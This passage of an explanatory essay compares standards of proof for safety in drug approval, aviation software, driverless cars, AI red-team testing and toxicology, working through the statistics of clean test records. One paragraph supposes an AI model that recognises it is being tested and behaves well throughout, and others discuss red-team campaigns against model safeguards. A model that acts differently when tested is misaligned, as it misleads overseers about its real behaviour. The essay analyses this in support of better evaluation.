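A trial can be designed with all these features and still fail to meet the standard. The result may be biased if many patients drop out, or if a side effect reveals who is taking the drug. The second problem matters most when the outcome depends on effort or opinion, such as how far a patient walks in six minutes.

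For decades the FDA generally read the law as requiring at least two such trials, "each convincing on its own", in the words of the 2019 version of its guidance. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would do at least as well less than 2.5% of the time (a one-sided significance level of 0.025). The probability that a useless drug passes two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

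That figure is the probability that a useless drug passes. Patients care about the probability that a drug which passed is useless, and this depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 do, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect (its power).

| | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of passing drugs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
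| One trial | 90 of 100 | about 22 of 900 | 80% |
| Two trials | 81 of 100 | fewer than 1 of 900 | 99% |

*Creating falseness* has a similar example with weaker trials. If 10% of the hypotheses are again true, and the trials have 80% power and a 5% significance level, about 36% of the positive results are false. The second trial in the table also has a drawback, because it rejects nine more drugs that work.

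The calculation treats chance as the only source of error, and guarding against chance alone is a weak reason to require two trials. In *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?*, Zhan, Kunz and Stallard (2022) compared two trials with a single trial that has the same total number of patients and must meet the 1-in-1,600 standard by itself. If the drug works equally well in everyone, the single trial is better. In the example above, it would pass about 91 of the 100 working drugs, compared with 81 for two trials. But if the drug works in only one of two patient populations, good results in that population can make up for the lack of effect in the other, and the pooled trial no longer reliably protects against error.

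The better argument for a second trial is that the first may be biased, fraudulent or dependent on something peculiar to one hospital. A second trial guards against these problems only if it doesn't share them. Suppose a design flaw makes 2% of useless drugs look effective every time. If both trials use that design, about 18 useless drugs pass along with the 81 that work, and the share of passing drugs that work falls from 99% back to about 81%. This is why the FDA considers two trials with different designs more persuasive than two identical ones.

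### The one-trial default of 2026

Since 1997, Congress has allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and the agency has done so increasingly often. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the share of approvals supported by two pivotal trials (the controlled trials on which an approval mainly rests) fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% in 2015–2017. By 2024, 66% of new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre relied on one trial, according to figures in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

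In February 2026 Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept the arithmetic behind requiring two trials but argue that it suits the testing of inert substances. Companies now usually know how a drug acts on the body and can check its effect on intermediate measures before a large trial. Prasad and Makary add that a second trial can't make up for a bad design, and that a single pivotal trial may cost $30 million to $150 million. They would still ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism is unclear or the outcome is short-term or indirect.

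Their argument depends on how likely a drug is to work before its pivotal trial. If half of the drugs that reach this stage work, instead of a tenth, then 97% of the drugs that pass one trial work. That is close to the share when only a tenth work but two trials are required. So the policy is reasonable for drugs with strong biological evidence, and much riskier for the rest. But that evidence often comes from the company that hopes to sell the drug, and may be too optimistic. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab had two trials of identical design, one positive and one negative, so a company that ran only one of them could have got either result.

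Much of the criticism concerned how the change was announced. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, objected that a two-page opinion piece could not replace a detailed explanation of who had been consulted and what data supported the change. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the factors listed in the piece were reasonable but wanted more detail. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led the FDA's main drug centre, said the change and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving the agency. Al-Faruque (2026) reports all three reactions in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies used to have to argue that one trial was enough, whereas the agency would now have to ask for a second. The change therefore shifts part of the burden of proof to the agency, as well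 as changing the standard of proof.

The FDA's revised draft guidance, published in June, describes two ways to rely on a single trial. A company can combine an ordinary well-controlled trial with strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or it can run one "highly persuasive" trial, with an important outcome such as survival, and support it with early-stage data. Under the draft, 0.025 is not always the right level. A single trial at that level may not be enough if the drug was unlikely to work, while a looser level may be acceptable for a severe disease with no good treatment. In choosing the level, companies should consider the consequences of both kinds of wrong conclusion, which is the reasoning behind *B*/*L*. The draft doesn't specify how unlikely is too unlikely, or how loose the level may be.

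Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a new default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) treats it as one, while Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* points out that the text never establishes a new default. The guidance is still a draft, and the comment period ended on 22 September.

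Prasad left the FDA at the end of April and Makary in May. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* reports that in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that two of their other journal articles were not FDA policy. His letter did not settle the status of the one-trial article. Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December, and Sara Brenner is now acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). A company planning a trial in December 2026 can therefore expect the FDA to consider a single trial, but it can't count on a settled rule.

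### Safety has a looser standard

The FDA's strict "substantial evidence" standard applies only to a drug's benefit. For safety, the statute requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe under the conditions on its label, and the FDA must refuse a drug if the results don't show that it is. The law doesn't specify a number of trials or an error rate for safety. Since all drugs have side effects, the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks in the intended use. A 1 in 100 risk of death may therefore be acceptable for a cancer drug but would not be for a headache pill.

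Singh and Loke write that regulators have no agreed standard for telling a real safety problem from a false signal. The FDA can add a warning to a label when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association with a drug", but nobody has defined "reasonable". In 2009 about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions, such as prominent warnings and withdrawals, relied on individual case reports. The standard is loose for both companies and the FDA. A company can win approval without ruling out any particular level of harm, and the FDA can act against a drug on evidence too weak to prove a benefit. It is sensible to let the FDA act on such evidence, because a mistaken warning usually does much less harm than failing to notice that a drug is dangerous.

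The usual significance test starts from the assumption that the drug has no effect. The company must overturn that assumption to show a benefit, but when the question is injury, the assumption favours the company, especially in a small trial. Relying on one trial instead of two can make this worse by reducing the number of patients observed. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that a trial large enough to show a benefit may be too small or too short to judge safety, and that the company may then need a larger trial or another one.

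### When the FDA put a number on harm

The alarm over rosiglitazone came from Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, who pooled 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. The FDA's 2008 policy on diabetes drugs reversed the starting assumption. A new drug was now presumed to raise cardiovascular risk by 80% or more, and the company had to rule this out before selling it. If the top of the confidence interval for the increase was below 80% but not below 30%, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval.

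The FDA used two limits because the stricter one takes far more evidence to meet. In a trial with two equal groups and *d* cardiovascular events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√*d*. A drug that doesn't change the risk has a 90% chance of passing if the logarithm of the limit is at least 3.24 standard errors (1.96 for the 95% interval plus 1.28 for the power). So *d* must be about (6.48 / ln 1.8)², or 120 events, for the limit of 1.8, and (6.48 / ln 1.3)², or 610 events, for the limit of 1.3. If 20 in every 1,000 patients have an event each year, that means about 6,000 and 30,000 patient-years. The FDA let a drug reach patients after roughly a fifth of the evidence and had the company collect the rest while selling the drug.

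The trials met the limits, but they also found effects that the limits didn't cover. In a 2013 trial of saxagliptin with more than 16,000 patients, the risk ratio for the main cardiovascular events was 1.00 and the top of the confidence interval was 1.12. However, 3.5% of the patients on the drug went to hospital with heart failure, which was not one of the main events, compared with 2.8% on placebo. A 2015 trial meant to rule out harm from empagliflozin found a benefit, with 3.7% of patients on the drug dying of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo.

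The original alarm about rosiglitazone may have been false. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a reanalysis of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks. In its 2020 draft, the agency replaced the two ratios with minimum numbers of patients and years of exposure. These minimums give investigators a fair chance of detecting a common harm, but they don't limit how much harm is acceptable.

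### Thresholds in AI safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of the three leading American developers have no equivalent of 1.3 or 0.025. Their thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. The versions compared here are Anthropic's of February 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| | What triggers action | How sure the company must be | Who decides | What the revision changed |
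|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abilities such as significant help with biological or chemical weapons, or large speed-ups of AI research | A judgement in words | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Dropped a promise to stop training whenever safeguards were not ready |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Removed persuasion from the tracked risks and added a clause about competitors |
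| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels", with alert thresholds set below them | The remaining risk must be acceptable | An internal governance body | Added harmful manipulation and extended reviews to some internal uses |

In 2025 all three companies took precautions on uncertain evidence. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its weapons threshold. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind added safeguards to a version of Gemini 2.5 after it reached an alert threshold. These decisions resemble the FDA's warnings on "reasonable evidence". Filters cost a company little compared with the harm they may prevent, so it makes sense to add them even when the probability of harm is low.

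Stopping work is far more expensive, and commitments to do it have weakened. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. When it dropped the promise, it argued that tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a pause by one company would do little if others carried on. Both points are plausible, but safety decisions normally rely on ambiguous tests, and a standard of proof exists to settle what to do when the evidence is unclear.

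The dispute over Mythos 5.2 shows what a stated confidence level would add. Under a rule like the FDA's for diabetes drugs, Anthropic would have had to treat its speed-up threshold of 2 as crossed unless the top of the confidence interval was below 2. The top was 2.28. Such a rule specifies both who bears the burden of proof and how strong the evidence must be. Most AI thresholds concern abilities that are harder to measure than a speed-up, but a company could still publish its experts' estimate of the probability that a model has crossed one, and the probability at which it would act.

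The error-cost formula also shows why it matters who decides. Suppose that a release brings a benefit of 1 and that the worst failure would cause society a loss of 999. The threshold *B*/(*B* + *L*) is then 1 in 1,000. If a company gets the whole benefit but would bear only 1% of the loss, its own threshold is about 1 in 11, roughly 90 times as lax. Its staff may be honest about the probability of failure and still release a model that an outsider who accepted the same probability, but counted the whole loss, would hold back.

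OpenAI's clause about competitors raises a related problem. It lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that rival. The reasoning is sound for a single release, because a model adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But every developer can apply the same reasoning to the others, and standards across the industry can then drift towards those of the least careful developer.

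## What a clean test record can show

Much of the evidence for safety comes from tests in which nothing went wrong. These tests can't show that the rate of harm is zero, but they make high rates implausible. The rule of three gives the highest rate that remains plausible.

Suppose that each trial causes harm with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. A single trial passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

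(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact version, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which also works for very small studies and, if 0.05 is replaced, for other confidence levels. For example, the cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses any hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

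Ruling out rarer harms takes far more trials. If 1,500 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%. If a million people then took the drug, 2,000 cases of liver failure would be consistent with the trial. Similarly, suppose testers send an AI model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, and every reply is harmless. The limit is about 3/520, or 0.58%, which would still allow about 58,000 failures a day at ten million similar requests a day. The true number could be far lower or even zero, and a test of this size would usually find no failures in either case.

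### What drug trials can miss

Regulators accept that trials before approval will miss rare harms. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) contains ICH E1, a guideline shared by Europe, Japan and the United States. It covers drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. The table's last column applies the rule of three to the numbers of patients the guideline calls for.

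| Patients on the drug | Length of treatment | Upper limit if none suffers the harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short courses | 0.2% |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1% to 0.5% |
| 100 | One year | 3% |

The guideline does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 has a 22% chance of not appearing among 1,500 patients. Ruling out a harm that common with 95% to 99% confidence takes 3,000 to 5,000 patients with no cases, according to Bird and Hutton (2012), in *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, it takes 30,000 to 50,000.

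Harms that develop slowly are also easy to miss. Few patients are treated for a full year because there is evidence that most side effects first appear within a few months. But if a drug injures 1 patient in 200 towards the end of the first year, there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 patients treated for a year will be injured. The same drug would injure about 5,000 of a million long-term users.

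The rule of three also assumes that the harm almost never happens without the drug. Heart attacks occur in any large trial, so investigators cannot expect a clean result and have to compare rates between groups, which takes many more patients. Sixty patients without an event are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 20, but Bird and Hutton calculate that a trial needs 870 patients to reliably detect the difference between a monthly rate of 1 in 20 and one of 1 in 10. ICH E1 therefore recommends larger trials when a drug may add to a harm that is already common. It also recommends them when the benefit is small, or when animal tests or related drugs suggest a delayed or rare harm.

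### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems must be more reliable than any feasible test could confirm. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in civil airliners. A requirement this strict is reasonable because a critical system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

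By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to support this limit, which means running one machine continuously for about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

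Fixing each fault and extrapolating from the falling failure rate can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

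The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can't be confident that it hasn't until the repaired program has run for a long time without failing. AI companies face the same difficulty when they retrain a model after red-teaming, because clean results from the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that it behaves like the old one.

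Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such high reliability in complex software, even by combining several kinds of evidence. The airliner requirement, as they quote it, excludes software faults. They objected to such exemptions, arguing that engineers who set numerical limits for the rest of a system should set them for its software too.

Testing can sometimes run faster than real use. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. This doesn't help aircraft, because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. AI developers could shorten testing by running many copies of a model at once, provided that the extra trials are independent.

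### Driverless cars

Road deaths are common enough that the test mileage needed to show a car is safe is almost achievable. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million, miles without a death.

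The robotaxi company Waymo has now covered nearly that distance, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. But this doesn't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have at most one death about 20% of the time. If one death had occurred, the mileage needed would rise to about 435 million.

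Waymo has enough data to assess less severe outcomes. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

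A record doesn't have to be clean to be persuasive. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo had about 3, a gap far too large for chance to explain. A clean record can be much weaker evidence. Waymo had no such crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its dashboard reports a 100% reduction in each city. Based on human rates, about 10 would have been expected in Los Angeles, where cars only as safe as human drivers would have had a clean record by luck less than once in 20,000 tries. The chance would have been about 3% in Austin, where between 3 and 4 crashes were expected, and about 15% in Atlanta, where about 2 were expected.

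Automatic emergency braking may explain part of the difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers, but probably not most of it. It mainly prevents rear-end collisions, where Waymo's injury crashes were 48% below the human rate, while at intersections they were 96% below it. Critics often object to the choice of comparison, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human driver may be distracted or driving an old car, so the figures mainly show the value of emergency braking. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers.

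More seriously, the comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, in five urban areas with little snow. It also combines the miles from many versions of the software, so the latest version could still be worse than its predecessors. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations and minor incidents.

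An outside study supports the general finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, but in Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers (Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Nobody can make this comparison for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

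### How far a clean result should change a belief

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers. For harmful replies from an AI model there is usually no such benchmark, so the useful question is how much a clean result should change someone's opinion of the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers it by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model is dangerous and gives harmful replies at a rate *p*. Under the other, it is acceptable and does so at half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable:

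[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

After the test, the odds that the model is dangerous are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful replies to 1 in 100 prompts and an acceptable one to half as many. The dangerous model would get through 520 prompts without a harmful reply 0.5% of the time, and the acceptable one 7.4% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 0.07, so someone who thought it 50% likely that the model was dangerous should lower that to 7% after a clean test. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is again half that, the probabilities are 59% and 77%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should go only from 50% to 44%.

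For small *p*, reaching a ratio of τ takes about −ln τ / (*p*/2) prompts. Kaur's figures show how quickly the requirement grows.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds of danger | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

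Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only if the dangerous rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. At ten million requests a day, that rate would produce 140 harmful replies daily. Kaur does not claim that any weapons-related harm is rarer than this, since nobody has good measurements of such rates. The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about budgets, and with a million independent prompts the threshold would be ten times lower.

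The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to detect common harms but far too few to detect rare ones.

### When one failure outweighs a clean record

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful reply as evidence. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000, the harmful reply is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54 while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. The two are equally strong at a rate of about 1.3 in 1,000. Above that rate the clean result is stronger, because a dangerous model would probably have given at least one harmful reply. At 2 in 1,000, for example, a clean result divides the odds by 1.7 and a single harmful reply multiplies them by 1.2.

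Kaur's headline example sets the dangerous rate at 1 in 100, where a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But both results are evidence that the model is acceptable, because in 520 replies a dangerous model would produce about five harmful ones and an acceptable model between two and three. The dangerous rate must be between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000 for a single failure to be evidence of danger and a clean result to outweigh it.

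None of this applies when the question is whether a model can produce a particular output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. One reproducible example then nearly proves that it can, but if the output is very rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't. This is often the more important question for the worst harms, because an attacker who finds a reliable method can use it repeatedly.

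### Better tests and larger ones

The number of prompts matters less if each trial is good at separating dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to extract harmful help, and would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Testers would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts with a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000 to get the same evidence.

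Now suppose that a different team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones. Its failure gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. Even five independent failures by this team would be weaker evidence than one failure by the first. Both teams have the same success rate against dangerous models, so publishing that figure alone would hide the difference. (Kaur's percentages are illustrations, not measurements of real teams.)

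To use this calculation, a company has to know how often its testers succeed against a model that is dangerous. It can measure this by having them test a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often the testers caught them. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that those models are acceptable.

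### Why independence matters most

All of these calculations assume independent trials, but the prompts used to test AI models are often correlated. Many test sets consist of small variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions give less information than ten unrelated requests. A standard approximate correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result rises from 0.58% to about 2%.

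In red teaming, an expert who sends a hundred requests, adjusting each in response to the last, has run one trial. Treating Trajectory Labs' roughly 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 as independent would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.05%. But if the testers built on their earlier attempts, as people who attack safeguards normally do, the real number of trials was much smaller. Running several campaigns from scratch with different people would give a better count.

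The worst case is a model that recognises a test and decides to behave well throughout. That one decision determines every reply, so the correlation is 1 and, after the correction, any number of prompts of the same kind counts as a single trial.

Companies rarely publish enough data for readers to apply these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which testers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced at least one reply that was more harmful than a standard refusal, but the report omits the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful reply (between 0.33% and 3.09%), but not how often users would receive one.

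Conclusions from a clean record also assume that the definition of a harmful reply stayed the same throughout the test. A stricter definition counts more replies as harmful, which makes harm easier to detect. The prompts must also resemble real use, because a clean result on one kind of request puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another.

### What prior knowledge can replace

Testers need fewer trials if they already have good reason to think that a system is safe. Statisticians represent such knowledge as a prior, a probability assigned before the test. Suppose that a false assurance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so that a regulator should accept a model only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. Suppose also that a dangerous model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000. If the odds of danger start at 1 to 1, the regulator needs to see 9,204 prompts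 without a failure. If they start at 1 to 10, it needs 4,602. If they start at 1 to 100, it needs no test.

The same trade-off applies to the upper limit on a failure rate. One common type of prior treats earlier evidence as a number of clean trials already seen. If that evidence is worth 2,000 clean trials, another 1,000 are enough to reach a limit of 1 in 1,000. If there is no such evidence and every failure rate is considered equally likely beforehand, *n* clean trials give only about a 50% chance that the next *n* will also be clean.

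Any error in the prior carries over to the conclusion. A company could test aircraft software for a million hours and claim to have met the limit of one failure in a billion hours, but only with a prior worth more than 2.99 billion clean hours, so the test would have contributed almost nothing. Waymo's combined mileage also depends on prior knowledge, because miles driven by older software are evidence about the current version only if the updates haven't made it much worse. That is a reasonable assumption for a company that tests each update, but it still needs its own evidence. For deaths, Waymo points to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. How much those results can replace real miles depends on how accurate the simulations are.

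Prior knowledge can also increase the amount of testing needed. If a related drug has caused a rare injury, ICH E1 calls for a larger trial, even if the new drug has a clean record so far. Developers have a reason to prefer priors that shorten a test, and they usually know more about their own systems than anyone who might challenge those priors.

Kaur proposes that companies publish the likelihood ratio along with the prior and the error costs behind their decision, so that readers can substitute their own prior. After 520 clean replies and with a dangerous rate of 1 in 100, a reader who began with a 10% probability that the model was dangerous should end at about 0.8%, and one who began at 90% should end at about 40%.

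## From the test to the real world

Even a test large enough to rule out a rare harm rules it out only under the test's conditions. Workers may breathe a chemical for decades, and users ask AI models for things no tester thought of. Claims about safety outside the test therefore depend on extrapolation. Toxicologists have the most explicit rules for extrapolating, because they can rarely experiment on people.

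### Four steps from hazard to risk

The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 1983 report that toxicologists call the "Red Book", divides the work into four steps:

- Hazard identification asks whether a substance can cause a given harm, such as cancer. The evidence comes from studies of people, animal experiments, tests on cells and comparisons with similar molecules.
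- Dose-response assessment estimates how often the harm occurs at each dose.
- Exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people take in, for how long, and which groups take in the most.
- Risk characterisation combines the dose-response and exposure estimates to predict how many people will suffer the harm, and describes the uncertainties.

Most of the extrapolation happens in the dose-response step, because laboratory animals usually receive far higher doses than people do. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025), written for American judges, explains why such high doses are used. If a realistic dose gives a tumour to 1 animal in 100, and 6 in 100 develop one anyway, an experiment with 100 treated and 100 untreated animals would find about 7 tumours against 6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At ten times the dose, it would find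 about 16 against 6. To detect a risk of one in a million, researchers would need either millions of animals or 100,000 times the realistic dose.

Researchers then have to estimate the effect of a low dose from the effect of a high one, and the data don't determine how to do it. The Red Book committee plotted several mathematical curves that fitted the same mouse experiment about equally well but gave widely different predictions at low doses. No feasible experiment could settle which curve was right. The largest on record at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that added 1% more tumours.

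The choice of dose-response curve depends on biology. For most kinds of harm, toxicologists assume a threshold dose below which the body copes. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, regulators have generally assumed that risk is proportional to dose, so that half the dose brings half the risk and no dose is entirely safe. Scientists still argue about this assumption. High doses can also overwhelm the body's defences and cause damage that would never occur at ordinary doses, so tests at high doses can produce false alarms.

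### From rats to people

Where a threshold is plausible, the traditional starting point is the highest dose that caused no observed harm, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). A typical study lasts 90 days and uses at least three doses and an untreated group, with ten male and ten female rats at each dose.

This measure is weak because finding no harm in a small study does not rule out a substantial risk. If none of 20 rats shows any harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is still about 14%. A smaller or cruder study is also less likely to detect harm, so it tends to produce a higher "safe" dose.

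Regulators have largely replaced the no-observed-adverse-effect level with the benchmark dose. Researchers fit a curve to the results from all the doses and find the dose that would cause a small, specified effect, such as harm in 10% of animals. They then use the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose as the starting point for setting a limit. A small study has a wide interval and therefore gives a lower starting point, so a company that wants a higher limit has a reason to run a better study.

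Regulators normally divide the starting point by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than rats, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. Since 1996 US law has generally required a further factor, usually ten, when children or pregnant women are likely to be exposed to a pesticide. These factors are defaults rather than measurements of the particular substance, and agencies can raise them when the data are poor.

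According to the National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023), the method assumes that harms in laboratory mammals predict harms in people unless there is evidence to the contrary. The report also repeats an older criticism that assessors leave out chemicals nobody has studied, which in effect treats them as harmless.

### A worked example: aspartame

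The sweetener aspartame shows the calculation from start to finish. JECFA, an expert committee on food additives that advises two United Nations agencies, relied on a study in which rats ate aspartame for 104 weeks. Even the highest dose, 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, caused no observed harm. The acceptable daily intake is therefore:

4,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 40 mg per kilogram of body weight a day

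At the limit of 40 mg per kilogram of body weight, an adult who weighs 70 kg can consume 2,800 mg of aspartame a day, or 9 to 14 cans of diet drink at 200 to 300 mg a can. JECFA's *Summary and Conclusions* (2023) estimates daily intake among heavy consumers at up to 12 mg per kilogram for adults and 20 for children. Both figures are below the limit, and the committee concluded that aspartame in the diet was not a health concern.

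*Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) reports that on the same day the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". As with processed meat, the category reflects the strength of the evidence, not the risk at ordinary doses, so the classification doesn't contradict JECFA's finding.

Dividing the dose is easier than choosing which dose to start from. Because 4,000 mg was the highest dose in the study, the dose that harms rats could be much higher, and the limit could be stricter than necessary. On the other hand, JECFA found deficiencies in all twelve animal cancer studies it reviewed. It set aside the studies by one research group that had found more tumours, partly because that group let most of the animals live until they died naturally, and cancer becomes more common with age. If the committee had accepted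 those results, it would have needed a different starting point.

### Six volunteers in London

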